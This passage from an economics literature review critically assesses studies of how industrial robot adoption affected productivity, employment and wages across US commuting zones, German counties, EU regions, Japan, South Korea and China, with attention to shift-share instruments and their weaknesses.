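| Median | 0.521 (0.118) | 0.302 (0.090) |
| 90th percentile | 0.459 (0.249) | 0.218 (0.165) |

They read the decline in the coefficients down each column as evidence that robots help the least productive sectors most, but the percentiles rank industries by productivity growth, not by productivity level. A highly productive industry in a bad decade would be near the bottom. The estimates are also too imprecise to establish a decline. The coefficients at the 10th and 90th percentiles differ by 0.124 in the first period and 0.167 in the second, while the standard errors at the 90th are 0.249 and 0.165. For 1997–2007, the pattern reverses without country fixed effects, with the coefficient rising from 0.424 at the 10th percentile to 0.848 at the 90th. The fall in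 the coefficients between the two periods is more reliable, since it appears at every percentile estimated.

### Two answers from the same researchers

Bekhtiar and colleagues also extended their reanalysis to 2008–2015. In the first version, from February 2021, they found no significant effect of robots on productivity in 13 countries over that period. If the estimates refer to plain seven-year changes, doubling them makes them roughly comparable with those for 1993–2007, which is twice as long.

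| Effect on log output per hour | 1993–2007 | 2008–2015, doubled |
|---|---|---|
| All industries, ordinary regression | 0.663 (0.236) | 0.012 (0.218) |
| All industries, 2SLS | 1.051 (0.380) | 0.378 (0.338) |
| Manufacturing, ordinary regression | 0.024 (0.191) | 0.034 (0.122) |
| Manufacturing, 2SLS | 0.210 (0.454) | 0.170 (0.262) |

The effect disappears only in the sample with all industries. Within manufacturing, the estimates for the two periods are nearly the same, because with these controls there was little effect even before 2007. The fall therefore comes mostly from comparing manufacturing with industries such as construction and education, the same comparison that inflated the earlier estimates. Anything that slowed manufacturing relative to the rest of the economy after 2007 would look like a weaker effect of robots. Almeida and Sequeira's study has the same weakness, since it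 includes farming, utilities, construction and education in both periods.

In the revised version, from December 2021, Bekhtiar and colleagues started the sample in 2010 instead and kept only manufacturing and mining. The estimated productivity effects were similar in size to those for 1993–2007 but too imprecise to be statistically significant. They dropped 2008 and 2009 because including those years gave much lower estimates, probably due to the financial crisis.

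A five-year change is a weak basis for either conclusion. It was multiplied by 2.8 to make it comparable with a fourteen-year change, which also multiplied the noise by 2.8. The starting year also matters more over a shorter period. If output per hour in car plants was still 5 per cent below normal in 2010, a recovery by 2015 would add one percentage point a year to their growth. Because carmakers bought many of the robots, the regression could attribute that recovery to robots. Over fourteen years, the same recovery would add less than 0.4 points a year.

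### Data, crisis or diminishing gains

Changes in the data explain part of the disagreement between studies, but probably not the fall in the estimated effect after 2007. Bekhtiar and his co-authors compare an older release of EU KLEMS with the 2017 release, which has data on workers' age and skill only for manufacturing as a whole. Almeida and Sequeira use one newer release for both periods and still find a large drop. Their estimate for 1997–2007 is, if anything, larger per year than the one Graetz and Michaels found for 1993–2007.

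The IFR's robot counts also have two breaks in the later period, one when the American figures were separated from those of Canada and Mexico and one when some deliveries began to be withheld in 2014. Random errors from these breaks would shrink the ordinary least squares estimate but should not bias the 2SLS estimate. The 2SLS estimate also fell by about 60 per cent, so random errors probably don't explain the decline.

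The evidence for the financial crisis as an explanation is more direct, since leaving out its two worst years restored the size of the estimates in the revised reanalysis. But the crisis cannot explain everything, because Graetz and Michaels found that 2SLS estimates were already lower for 2000–2007, before it began, than for 1993–2000.

That earlier decline fits diminishing gains, which Almeida and Sequeira connect with the wider slowdown in rich economies, but a coefficient on ranks is a poor test of this explanation because it doesn't reflect how many more robots the top industries added than the bottom ones. If the leading industries added eight robots per million hours in one period and four in the next, the coefficient would roughly halve even if each robot raised productivity as much as before. Testing for diminishing gains requires estimating the effect per robot in each period, using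 the same industries and the same data release.

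## Regional exposure to robots: Acemoglu and Restrepo on the United States

Regional data capture effects of robots that industry data miss, such as lost business at a café near a car plant. The IFR counts robots by country and industry, not by region, so Acemoglu and Restrepo use the industries that were located in each part of the United States to estimate how many robots it added. Their regions are 722 commuting zones, which are groups of counties that approximate local labour markets and together cover the mainland.

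### Building exposure from industry data

The estimate, called exposure to robots, combines national adoption in each industry with the local mix of jobs:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × robots added per thousand workers in that industry)

Economists call this a shift-share design, in which the shifts are the industry adoption rates and the shares are the local employment shares. Suppose carmakers add 60 robots per thousand workers and every other industry adds 0.5. Carmaking provides 10 per cent of jobs in region A and 1 per cent in region B.

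| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of cars | 10% × 60 = 6.0 | 1% × 60 = 0.6 |
| Contribution of everything else | 90% × 0.5 = 0.45 | 99% × 0.5 = 0.495 |
| Exposure, robots per thousand workers | 6.45 | about 1.1 |

The formula assumes that a car plant in region A bought robots at the same rate as car plants elsewhere. If region A's plant bought none, the region's exposure is still 6.45. Acemoglu and Restrepo could not check this against actual robot counts, but they found more robot integrators, the firms that install and program robots, in zones with higher exposure.

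They also adjust adoption for the growth of the industry, because a firm that builds a second identical factory buys more robots without automating anything:

adjusted adoption = (robots added / workers in 1990) − output growth × (robots at the start / workers in 1990)

If an industry starts with 10 robots per thousand 1990 workers and its output grows by 40 per cent, growth alone would take it to 14. If it ends with 16, its adjusted adoption is 2 rather than 6. In practice the adjustment changes little. Between 1993 and 2007, the unadjusted increase in robots per 1990 worker accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in adjusted adoption across industries. The exception is electronics, which already had many robots in 1993 and then grew quickly.

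Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate two measures of exposure. The first, whose effect they want to estimate, combines American robot adoption with each zone's mix of jobs in 1990. The second, which serves as the instrument, combines average adoption in the five European countries mentioned earlier with each zone's mix of jobs in 1970. Robots bought in the 1980s, or a temporary boom in that decade, could not have altered the 1970 mix. They left Germany out of the European average because it was so far ahead that its adoption might be a poor guide to American trends.

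The American version is the cruder of the two because the IFR has no industry figures for the United States before 2004. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore took the change from 2004 to 2007 and scaled it up to fourteen years. Any random error this causes should not bias the 2SLS estimate. When they instead filled in the missing years using the growth of the total American robot stock, the main employment estimate changed only from −0.39 to −0.40.

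Exposure on the European measure varies widely across zones. Many zones added between 0.27 and 0.67 robots per thousand workers, while some in the Rust Belt and Texas added between five and ten.

### Value added and labour's share by industry

The paper's evidence on productivity comes from industries, not regions. Acemoglu and Restrepo regressed changes in 19 American industries on adjusted robot adoption in the five European countries. The table gives the results with controls for Chinese imports, manufacturing, and for textiles, paper and printing, which were shrinking for reasons unrelated to robots. Standard errors are in brackets.

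| Outcome | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers |
|---|---|
| Value added, 1992–2007 | 0.13% a year faster growth (0.06) |
| Employment, 1993–2007 | −0.75% (0.35) |
| Wage bill, 1993–2007 | −0.92% (0.42) |
| Labour's share of value added, 1992–2007 | −0.80 percentage points (0.28) |

An increase of 0.13 per cent a year adds up to about 1.9 per cent over fifteen years. With 0.75 per cent fewer workers, value added per worker would be about 2.7 per cent higher. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effect on labour productivity directly and found it positive and significant. They take this as confirmation of the result in Graetz and Michaels.

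The size is also comparable. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.56 robots per million hours. The raw-density coefficient from Bekhtiar and colleagues (0.035) implies a gain of about 1.9 per cent for an increase of that size.

Both figures are large for the number of robots involved. If a robot does the work of three people, as Acemoglu and Restrepo assume, one robot per thousand workers replaces 0.3 per cent of the workforce and raises output per worker by about that much. The regression estimate is nine times as large. As in the study by Graetz and Michaels, the estimate probably includes the effect of other changes in the industries that bought robots.

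The results are also less exact than the standard errors suggest. If value added rises by 1.9 per cent and the wage bill falls by 0.92 per cent, labour's share falls by about 2.8 per cent, which is 1.7 percentage points if it starts at 60 per cent. The direct estimate of the fall in labour's share is less than half of that. Different data sources and weights may explain the gap, but none of these estimates is reliable to within a factor of two.

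Using European adoption does not remove bias from other changes, such as new design software, that car firms on both continents made along with robots. For employment and the wage bill, Acemoglu and Restrepo could also compare the same industry in 1993–2000 and 2000–2007. With industry fixed effects, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the wage bill by 1.5 per cent (standard error 0.5), so the fall in labour demand does not come only from industries that were shrinking throughout. Their data did not allow this comparison for value added or productivity, so those estimates rely on 19 observations and a few controls. They call the industry results mostly descriptive.

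### Employment and wages in commuting zones

The regional regressions relate changes in employment and wages between 1990 and 2007 to exposure to robots. Employment is the share of the population in private-sector jobs. Wages are hourly, and Acemoglu and Restrepo compare workers of the same age, sex, race and education. Otherwise, the average wage could rise simply because low-paid workers lost their jobs.

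One more robot per thousand workers on the European measure lowers a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.45 percentage points and its wages by 0.88 per cent relative to other zones. The same increase predicts 1.15 more robots per thousand workers on the American measure, so the 2SLS estimates are 0.45/1.15 = 0.39 points for employment and 0.88/1.15 = 0.77 per cent for wages. If regions A and B in the example above were American commuting zones, their exposure would differ by about 5.4 robots per thousand workers. Region A's employment rate would then fall by about 2.1 points more than region B's, and its wages by about 4 per cent more.

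The employment estimate amounts to about six jobs per robot. One robot per thousand workers is about 0.6 robots per thousand people, and it reduces the number of people in work by 3.9 per thousand, or 6.5 per robot. That is about twice the three workers a robot is assumed to replace, because the estimate includes jobs lost when local incomes fall. Manufacturing accounts for only 0.16 of the 0.45 points, and construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs. About three quarters of the additional people without work left the labour force, and the rest were looking for a job. Some people moved away, though the evidence for this is less consistent.

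Acemoglu and Restrepo use their model of trade between zones to derive national effects, which are smaller than the local ones. Nationally, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the employment rate by 0.2 percentage points, or 3.3 jobs per robot, and wages by 0.42 per cent.

### What this implies for output per hour

None of the regional estimates measures productivity. Acemoglu and Restrepo do not estimate the effect of robots on the value added of commuting zones, and employment can fall whether productivity rises, falls or stays the same.

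Suppose a zone has 1,000 workers who each produce 100 and earn 60. After the robots arrive, 990 workers earn 59.54 each, which matches the estimated falls of about 1 per cent in employment and 0.77 per cent in wages. If the zone still produces 100,000, value added per worker rises by 1 per cent and labour's share falls from 60 to 58.9 per cent. If jobs and wages fall by the same amounts but production drops to 98,500 because shops and builders lose customers, value added per worker falls by 0.5 per cent and labour's share falls to 59.8 per cent.

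Most of the lost jobs are outside manufacturing, which makes the second case a real possibility. A car plant that replaces a worker with a robot makes the same number of cars with fewer people, but a restaurant that lays off a cook because fewer customers come in also serves fewer meals.

Income data do not settle the question either. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that exposure to robots reduced wage income in a commuting zone and had no significant effect on its other income. But the owners of a car plant in Michigan may live in New York or Tokyo, so higher profits at the plant may not appear in local incomes.

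The paper does contain one national productivity figure. In the model, one more robot per thousand workers raises productivity in the tradable sector, which is mainly manufacturing, by 0.33 per cent. This follows almost entirely from the assumptions. The tradable sector has 18 per cent of employment, so one robot per thousand workers in the economy is 5.6 per thousand in that sector. They do the work of 16.7 people per thousand, or 1.67 per cent of the sector's labour. The formula from the task model then gives

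0.67 (labour share) × 1.67% (labour's tasks automated) × 0.3 (assumed cost saving) = 0.33%

Regional data on jobs and wages determine other parts of the model, but they provide no independent check on this number. The industry regression, applied to the same 5.6 robots, would give a gain of about 15 per cent in value added per worker. A little of the gap arises because the model's figure measures cost savings, as TFP does, rather than value added per worker. This explains only a little because replacing 1.67 per cent of the labour would raise output per worker by only about 1.7 per cent. Either robots came with large improvements that the model leaves out, or the industry regression's estimate includes gains that robots did not cause.

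### Trends before 1990, car towns and other shocks

The regional estimates are causal if, without robots, zones with more exposure would have had the same changes in employment and wages as zones with less, after adjusting for the control variables. These include the population's age, race and education, the share of jobs in manufacturing, Chinese import competition and the share of routine jobs.

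Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this in several ways. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers, on the European measure, affects the employment rate. The estimates are those before the division by 1.15.

| Regression | Effect on employment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 1990–2007 | −0.45 (0.06) |
| Same regression for 1970–1990 | 0.01 (0.07) |
| Controlling for how each zone's industries did in 1970–1990 | −0.41 (0.05) |
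| Without the ten most exposed zones | −0.57 (0.14) |
| Exposure through the car industry | −0.46 (0.07) |
| Exposure through all other industries | −0.37 (0.12) |
| Controlling for growth in IT capital | −0.45 (0.06) |
| Controlling for growth in value added | −0.48 (0.06) |

If exposed zones had already been in decline, exposure after 1993 would predict falling employment before 1990, when there were few robots. The estimate is 0.01, which gives no sign of an earlier decline. But the estimate for 1970–1990 is −0.16 (standard error 0.17) without the ten most exposed zones and −0.22 (0.15) with every zone weighted equally. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but they are about 30 and 40 per cent of the corresponding estimates for 1990–2007, so a modest earlier decline in smaller manufacturing areas is hard to exclude.

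The test for earlier trends also misses anything that began after 1990. Detroit and the other nine zones with the highest exposure are mostly car-making areas in Michigan and Ohio, and American carmakers had troubles besides automation in these years. Leaving these zones out makes the estimate larger but more than doubles its standard error.

Splitting exposure into cars and all other industries is a more informative check, because zones that specialise in plastics or metal products did not share Detroit's problems. Exposure through other industries has a similar effect to exposure through cars, and the difference is not statistically significant. The wage estimates are −0.91 per cent for cars and −0.72 per cent for other industries, but the second is much less certain, with a standard error of 0.33.

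Import competition is a common shock that could undermine the European instrument. Across manufacturing industries, however, robot adoption has a correlation of −0.39 with growth in imports from China, so the industries hurt most by Chinese competition tended to adopt fewer robots. Robots in Germany, Japan and South Korea may also have reduced American employment by making foreign products cheaper. The estimates remained similar when Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for exports from these three countries, imports from Mexico and offshoring.

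In the table's last two regressions, the coefficients on the controls for IT capital and growth in value added are positive, the one on value added clearly so. Zones whose industries expanded gained jobs relative to others, while zones whose industries added robots lost them. This supports the idea that automation differs from other kinds of growth. It does not show that productivity growth creates jobs, because an industry's value added can grow through demand alone.

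### Exogenous shares or exogenous shifts

Since 2018 econometricians have worked out more precisely when a shift-share estimate is causal. In *A Practical Guide to Shift-Share Instruments*, Borusyak, Hull and Jaravel (2025) describe two ways to get a causal estimate, one based on exogenous shares and the other on many exogenous shifts, where exogenous means unrelated to the other causes of the outcome.

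If the shares are exogenous, a region's mix of industries is unrelated to other causes of changes in its employment. In the example, region A, with 10 per cent of its jobs in cars, would have developed like region B, with 1 per cent, if there had been no robots. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Sorkin and Swift (2018), in *Bartik Instruments*, argue that researchers using the standard method, named after the economist Timothy Bartik, should state their assumption in these terms. The method is equivalent to using each industry's local employment share as a separate instrument. The adoption rates affect how strongly the instrument predicts robots, but it is the shares that must be unrelated to other shocks.

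*Quasiexperimental Shift-Share Research Designs*, an earlier paper by Borusyak and his co-authors, shows that if the industry shocks are as good as random, the estimate is valid even when the shares are related to other trends. Suppose a lottery decided which industries could use robots. Car towns might be declining for other reasons, but cars would be no more likely to win than food or furniture. Over many industries, towns that depend on the winning industries would have about the same other troubles as towns that depend on the rest.

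That argument requires many industries of comparable importance. If one industry receives most of the robots, the researcher cannot separate the effect of robots from that of everything else that happened in that industry. The American data come close to this case, so the regional estimates depend mainly on the industry shares being exogenous. This is why the tests for trends before 1990 and for the car industry matter.

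### How much depends on cars

Rotemberg weights measure this dependence. A shift-share 2SLS estimate is a weighted average of the estimates a researcher would get by using one industry's employment share at a time as the instrument:

overall estimate = sum over industries of (weight × estimate using that industry's share alone)

The weights sum to one, but some can be negative. With only two regions, an industry's weight is its contribution to the difference in exposure, divided by the whole difference. In the example, cars contribute 6.0 − 0.6 = 5.4 and other industries 0.45 − 0.495 = −0.045, for a total of 5.355. The weight is 5.4/5.355 = 1.008 on cars and −0.008 on other industries. Other industries have a negative weight because region A has fewer of those jobs but greater overall exposure to robots.

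With hundreds of regions and controls, the calculation uses the relationship between each industry's share and American exposure across all regions, but the interpretation is the same. Acemoglu and Restrepo report that the car industry has 50 to 90 per cent of the weight in their main regressions, and that its share of jobs explains 67 per cent of the variation in exposure. They acknowledge that the results may therefore be sensitive to other shocks in car-making areas.

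Suppose that something other than robots, such as a shift of car production to Mexico, makes the estimate based on car shares too negative by 0.2 points. Because cars have a weight of 0.9, the overall estimate would be too negative by 0.18 points, almost half of the 0.39. The separate estimate for other industries is the best protection against this bias, so it deserves more attention than the main result.

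Cars were even more dominant in later years. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (Altindag, Taha and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same method for 2004 to 2016, when carmakers took 81 per cent of new American robots. Its main outcome is the number of people who apply for federal disability benefits, which fell by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents for each additional robot per thousand workers. Cars have a weight of 1.295, while electronics and industrial machinery each have a weight of about −0.085. An error of 0.2 in the estimate based on car shares would therefore shift the overall estimate by 0.26. The weights are so uneven that the 19 industries provide about as much information as two equally important ones would.

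This concentration also makes standard errors unreliable. The usual standard errors treat zones in different states as independent, but two car towns in different states depend on the same industry. Borusyak and his co-authors developed standard errors that allow for this, and Acemoglu and Restrepo found that using them made no systematic difference. With the same method, Altindag and colleagues got standard errors far smaller than the usual ones. They concluded that the method was understating the uncertainty, because it requires many unrelated shocks and they had about two. They kept the usual standard errors and listed the concentration as a limit on what the design can show.

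Their first stage has an F-statistic of 2,256, compared with about 34 for Acemoglu and Restrepo. The higher figure probably arises because both the American and the European measures mostly reflect where car jobs are, so it isn't evidence that the instrument is valid.

### Job losses before 2010 and gains afterwards

Later data change the regional results. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated their main regression for four periods.

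| Period | Employment rate, percentage points | Hourly wages, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2007 | −0.39 (0.09) | −0.77 (0.15) |
| 1990–2014 | −0.25 (0.08) | −1.13 (0.17) |
| 2000–2007 | −0.59 (0.07) | −1.19 (0.18) |
| 2000–2014 | −0.34 (0.07) | −1.60 (0.19) |

When Acemoglu and Restrepo extend the data to 2014, the employment effect shrinks by about 40 per cent and the wage effect grows. They suggest that wages kept falling in the affected areas and that this brought back some of the jobs.

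The disability study goes two years further and divides the years after 2004 into four parts. It finds a clear change of direction.

| Period | Effect on employment rate, percentage points |
|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | −0.19 (0.04) |
| 2007–2010 | −0.05 (0.05) |
| 2010–2013 | 0.14 (0.03) |
| 2013–2016 | 0.20 (0.04) |

The four figures add up to 0.10, the effect Altindag and colleagues estimated for the whole period, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Each figure is the effect of one more robot per thousand workers added over all twelve years, so the table mostly shows when jobs in robot-using areas disappeared and returned. It does not show whether robots installed in a given year had a better or worse effect than earlier ones.

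Chung and Lee (2023), in *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, found the same change of direction in 722 commuting zones between 2005 and 2016, using five-year intervals. They found that wages recovered along with employment, which conflicts with the growing wage losses Acemoglu and Restrepo found up to 2014. The two studies use different intervals and measure exposure over different years, and nobody seems to have reconciled their results.

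Chung and Lee's estimates are much larger than the others. *Why Robots and AI May Not Herald a Job Apocalypse* (2020), a summary of an early version of their paper by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that each additional robot replaced about 45 factory jobs in 2005–2010 and added 13 to 14 jobs in 2011–2016. It also reports that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by 6.8 per cent in the earlier period, about nine times Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate. ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, cites a gain of 13 to 16 jobs from the published version.

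No robot does the work of 45 people, even allowing for jobs lost at shops and suppliers. The estimate is more likely this large because the regression divides a large change in car towns' employment by a small number of robots. American carmakers were in crisis in these years, and two of the three largest went bankrupt in 2009. If a shock unrelated to robots reduced employment in car towns by 1 point for every robot per thousand workers they added over twelve years, and they had installed only a quarter of those robots by 2010, a regression for the early years would show a loss of 4 points for each robot per thousand workers. In the same way, the recovery in car sales after 2010 would appear as an employment gain from robots.

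Altindag and colleagues addressed this problem for disability applications. They controlled for the change in each zone's share of car jobs, and in another regression let trends differ by the zone's 1970 share. The fall in applications stayed about the same. They did not report these checks for the employment rate, so the car cycle remains a plausible reason for the change from employment losses to gains.

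Chung and Lee instead credit changes in how carmakers used robots, arguing that digitisation and automation raised labour productivity and created new tasks. According to *Will a robot take my job?*, a University of Notre Dame summary (DeStazio, 2023), they think productivity could rise in three ways. Robots may do a task more cheaply than people, newer robots may work faster than the ones they replace, and automation may create new tasks. Replacing an old robot with a faster one raises output without displacing anyone, so a mature car industry could plausibly add robots and workers together. Lee also mentions collaborative robots, which are built to stop when they touch a person, so they can work beside people instead of behind a fence.

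These explanations are reasonable, but job counts cannot confirm them. If productivity gains led car plants to expand, both employment and output per hour should have risen. If demand for cars recovered instead, employment would also have risen, and output per hour might have risen for a while as plants filled idle capacity. Distinguishing between the two requires data on what the regions produced.

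## Regional productivity in Europe and Asia

Germany's statistical office publishes national accounts by county, so researchers can measure output in the places where robots were installed, which the American studies could not do. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) uses Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure of exposure to compare 402 German counties and cities between 1994 and 2014. Its main results concern jobs, but an earlier draft also covers output per worker. One more robot per thousand workers raised output per worker by 0.53 per cent between 2004 and 2014 (standard error 0.27) and lowered labour's share of output by 0.44 percentage points (0.19). Output per worker grew about 1.75 per cent more over the decade in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th, or a little under 0.2 points a year. *German Robots*, a 2017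 paper by the same researchers, concluded that robots raised labour productivity but not wages.

Few other regional studies measure productivity. *Robot Penetration and Task Changes* (Arai, Fujiwara and Shirota, 2021) lists 13 studies of robots and the labour market. Only five report productivity results, all positive, and of these only the German study compares regions.

### How far to trust the German estimate

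The estimated effect is believable because it is less than twice the 0.3 per cent expected if each robot simply does the work of three people. The industry data of Graetz and Michaels imply a larger effect of about 1.9 per cent.

The estimate is 1.99 times its standard error, which just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, but that standard error does not account for shocks that hit all car-making towns at once. In the 2021 version, Dauth and colleagues added standard errors that do, and the one for manufacturing employment rose from 0.16 to 0.29. If the standard error for output per worker rose in the same proportion, it would be about 0.49, and the estimate would not be statistically distinguishable from zero. The 2021 version lists GDP per worker among its outcomes but contains no regression for it.

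The fall in labour's share adds little independent support. The share is pay per employee divided by the same output per worker, so any error that inflates a county's output also lowers its labour share.

The instruments combine robot adoption in the same industries in Spain, France, Italy, the United Kingdom, Finland, Norway and Sweden with each West German county's mix of jobs in 1984. They predict German exposure very well, with an F-statistic of 378 in the fullest regression. As in the American disability study, a first stage this strong probably means that both measures mostly show where the car jobs are. 2SLS estimates should then be close to those from an ordinary regression, and the estimates for manufacturing jobs are almost the same, −0.47 per cent against −0.44 in the online appendix. The seven instruments also pass a test of whether they give consistent estimates, but they all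 rely on the same local job shares and the same European car market, so they could all be biased in the same way.

### Factory jobs lost and service jobs gained

Dauth and colleagues estimate that a county lost 1.7 factory jobs and gained 2.0 jobs in other sectors for each additional robot. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. The table shows how one more robot per thousand workers affects employment, with the stricter standard errors in brackets.

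| Regression | Manufacturing jobs | Jobs in other sectors |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate, 1994–2014 | −0.47% (0.29) | 0.72% (0.46) |
| 1994–2007 only | −0.13% (0.27) | 0.40% (0.20) |
| Exposure through the car industry | −0.44% (0.33) | 0.71% (0.45) |
| Exposure through all other industries | −0.47% (0.54) | 0.07% (0.30) |
| 141 larger regions instead of 402 | −0.41% (0.44) | 0.43% (0.41) |

With these standard errors, neither half of the main result is statistically significant. The gain in other sectors also comes entirely from car regions. Dauth and colleagues suggest that robots raised productivity most in carmaking, perhaps because Germany exports so many cars. Strong foreign demand for German cars would have produced the same pattern even if robots had no effect.

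Moving workers from factories to services also affects regional productivity directly. In a hypothetical county of 100 workers, 30 work in a factory and produce 120 each, and 70 work in services and produce 60 each. Output is 7,800, or 78 per worker. Robots then let the factory make the same amount with 27 workers. If the other three find service jobs, output rises to 7,980 and output per worker rises by 2.3 per cent. If they stop working instead, output stays at 7,800 but output per worker rises by 3.1 per cent, because there are fewer workers.

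Regional output per worker therefore looks better in the case that is worse for the county. Output per resident distinguishes the two cases, since it rises by 2.3 per cent in one and not at all in the other. The German finding that total employment did not fall (the estimate is a rise of 0.07 per cent, with a standard error of 0.18) makes it less likely that the gain in output per worker came from people dropping out of work.

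Regional data also avoid a problem that outsourcing creates in industry data. When a car plant hands its cleaning to a contractor, it has fewer employees, so part of its recorded productivity gain may come from moving workers to another industry. The county's employment total still includes the contractor's staff.

### European regions and a Korean instrument

The European Union divides its territory into statistical regions called NUTS. The second level, NUTS-2, consists of areas such as Andalusia or Lombardy. Studies of these regions can pool several countries, each with its own robot counts. Researchers calculate exposure as Acemoglu and Restrepo do, but combine each region's mix of jobs with its own country's robot adoption. To build the instrument, they replace that country's adoption with adoption in a country outside the group.

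Suppose carmakers add 60 robots per thousand workers in Germany, 30 in Spain and 80 in South Korea. If a German and a Spanish region each have 10 per cent of their jobs in cars, the industry adds 6 to the German region's robot exposure and 3 to the Spanish region's. The instrument uses the Korean figure instead, so it is 8 for both regions. This removes the difference in robot adoption between German and Spanish carmakers, which may reflect home demand or wages, but keeps the difference between regions with many car jobs and regions with few.

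*Does robotization affect job quality?* (Antón, Fernández-Macías and Winter-Ebmer, 2020) uses this design for 80 regions, mostly NUTS-2, in 12 EU countries between 1995 and 2005. Its instruments are based on robot adoption in countries such as South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland and Australia. South Korea is useful because a European recession or a change in EU policy should have little effect on its factories. But Korean firms sell cars and electronics in Europe, so robots that make them more competitive may directly reduce output in European regions. Sweden is a weaker choice because it is also in the sample.

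The study measures working conditions rather than output. Robots made work more intense but had no clear effect on the physical environment or on workers' skills and discretion. If people on a robotised line work faster, output per hour rises partly from their extra effort, but a regression would attribute the whole gain to robots. The evidence is limited, though, because the 7,764 surveyed workers are spread over 80 regions and three survey years, or about 32 per region per year.

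Antón and colleagues ended their analysis in 2005 to avoid the financial crisis, which hit some regions far harder than others. When they extended it to 2015, the first stage was weak because the number of robots per thousand workers had grown little, from about 2.2 in 2005 to 2.75 in 2015.

### Japanese commuting zones

In *Robot, Employment, and Population*, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2019) compared about 300 Japanese commuting zones between 2002 and 2017. Japan's total robot stock had barely changed since the early 1990s because firms were replacing simple robots with better ones. Adachi and colleagues therefore counted only articulated robots, whose arms have at least three rotary joints and move much like human arms. The Japan Robot Association records how many of these robots each industry received.

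They used robot adoption in Germany as their instrument and found that employment grew faster in more exposed zones, mainly among people without a university degree. Population grew faster still, so the share of people in work fell, as it did in the United States, even though the number of jobs rose. They did not estimate output per worker.

German robot adoption is a questionable instrument for Japanese adoption because the two countries sell similar cars and machinery to the same customers. A worldwide boom in car sales would lead German carmakers to buy robots and Toyota's suppliers to hire, which would bias the estimated effect of robots on jobs upward. German robots may also take sales away from Japanese plants, which would bias the estimate downward, so the sign of the overall bias is unclear.

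### South Korean cities

Kim (2024), in *The impact of robots on labor demand*, studied the number of vacancies on a large government job site across 228 South Korean cities from 2010 to 2019, using robot adoption in Singapore as the instrument. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the growth of manufacturing vacancies over the period by 2.6 percentage points and had no clear effect on vacancies overall. The average city added 4.1 robots per thousand workers, which would account for about 11 points of the average 44-point fall in manufacturing vacancies. Because vacancies measure demand for new workers, these results do not show whether existing workers produced more.

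The first stage is strong, with an F-statistic of 104. Kim chose Singapore because its robot numbers and industries resembled South Korea's, but this resemblance also makes the instrument less credible. Both countries depend heavily on electronics, so a rise in world demand for chips would increase robot purchases and hiring in both. Kim acknowledges this risk and found that Singapore's robot adoption was unrelated to Korean industries' wages, profits, research spending or share of production workers in 2010. However, these checks cover only 18 industries and cannot detect a shock that arrived after 2010.

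The instrument does protect against events that affect only South Korea. In 2018, South Korea cut its automation tax credit for large firms from 7 to 3 per cent, and ITIF (2026) reports that robot installations in Korean industries then fell by 28 per cent relative to the same industries in Japan. This cut should not have affected factories in Singapore.

Firm data are the closest available evidence on Korean productivity. Park and Shin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Robots*, compared companies that adopted robots with similar companies that did not. Adopters added jobs, but their value added per worker did not rise. The survey records only whether a firm uses robots, so a company with one robot counts the same as one with a thousand. The robot data also begin only in 2017, and the gains may take longer to appear.

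### Chinese cities and provinces

Studies of Chinese cities and provinces more often make productivity their main outcome. Researchers typically measure local robot exposure by combining national robot counts with each area's mix of jobs, and use adoption in the United States or other rich countries as the instrument. This instrument is especially hard to defend for China because Chinese factories supply those countries. If American firms automate and move production home, Chinese exporting cities lose output for reasons unrelated to their own robots. Dauth and colleagues mention a study that uses American robots to explain changes in Mexican employment, and a direct link of this kind would invalidate the instrument.

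Some local governments in China have paid firms to replace workers with machines, and a city that subsidises robots may also offer cheap land or credit. An exposure measure built from national adoption doesn't show which cities paid these subsidies. If the measure used each city's own robot purchases instead, the estimated effect of robots would include the effect of the other support. The output data are also doubtful, since for years the provinces' reported GDP added up to more than the national total.

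Park and Shin cite two Chinese studies of firms rather than regions. One found that adopting robots raised firms' productivity. The other found that firms in Dongguan that received money to replace workers with machines advertised more jobs, mainly because they had become more productive. Neither result shows what happened to a whole city, where competitors without robots may have shrunk.

### The designs compared

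The table includes the American study for comparison. Effects are for one more robot per thousand workers, with standard errors in brackets.

| Area | Units and years | Adoption used as instrument | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, earlier draft | 402 counties, 2004–2014 | Seven European countries | Output per worker | 0.53% (0.27) |
| Germany, earlier draft | 372 counties, 2004–2014 | Seven European countries | Labour's share of output | −0.44 points (0.19) |
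| Germany | 402 counties, 1994–2014 | Seven European countries | Total employment | 0.07% (0.18) |
| European Union | 80 regions in 12 countries, 1995–2005 | South Korea, Sweden, Switzerland, Australia | Working conditions | More intense work |
| Japan | About 300 commuting zones, 2002–2017 | Germany | Employment and population | Both rise, population by more |
| South Korea | 228 cities, 2010–2019 | Singapore | Vacancies in manufacturing | −2.6 points |
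| United States | 722 commuting zones, 1990–2007 | Five European countries | Employment rate | −0.39 points (0.09) |

### Why the results differ

Job protection explains part of the contrast between Germany and the United States. German factory workers in exposed counties were more likely to stay at their original plant, often in a different occupation, and much of the fall in manufacturing jobs came from hiring fewer young people. In counties where union membership was above the median, this increase in the chance of staying was twice as large as in other counties. Manufacturing employment there fell by 0.26 per cent for each robot per thousand workers, compared with 0.75 per cent in the other counties, though neither figure is statistically significant with the stricter standard errors. A plant that keeps people it no longer needs for welding raises output per worker only if they produce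 something else, so strong protection may delay the productivity gain as well as the job losses.

Industry mix matters because companies can install robots in new factories or use them to replace workers in old ones. Between 2010 and 2019, South Korean carmakers added about 190 robots per thousand workers and electronics firms about 178. Kim attributes this to large investments in batteries, chips and displays. New plants in these industries raise both output and employment, whereas a robot that takes over welding in an existing plant raises output per worker mainly by reducing the number of welders.

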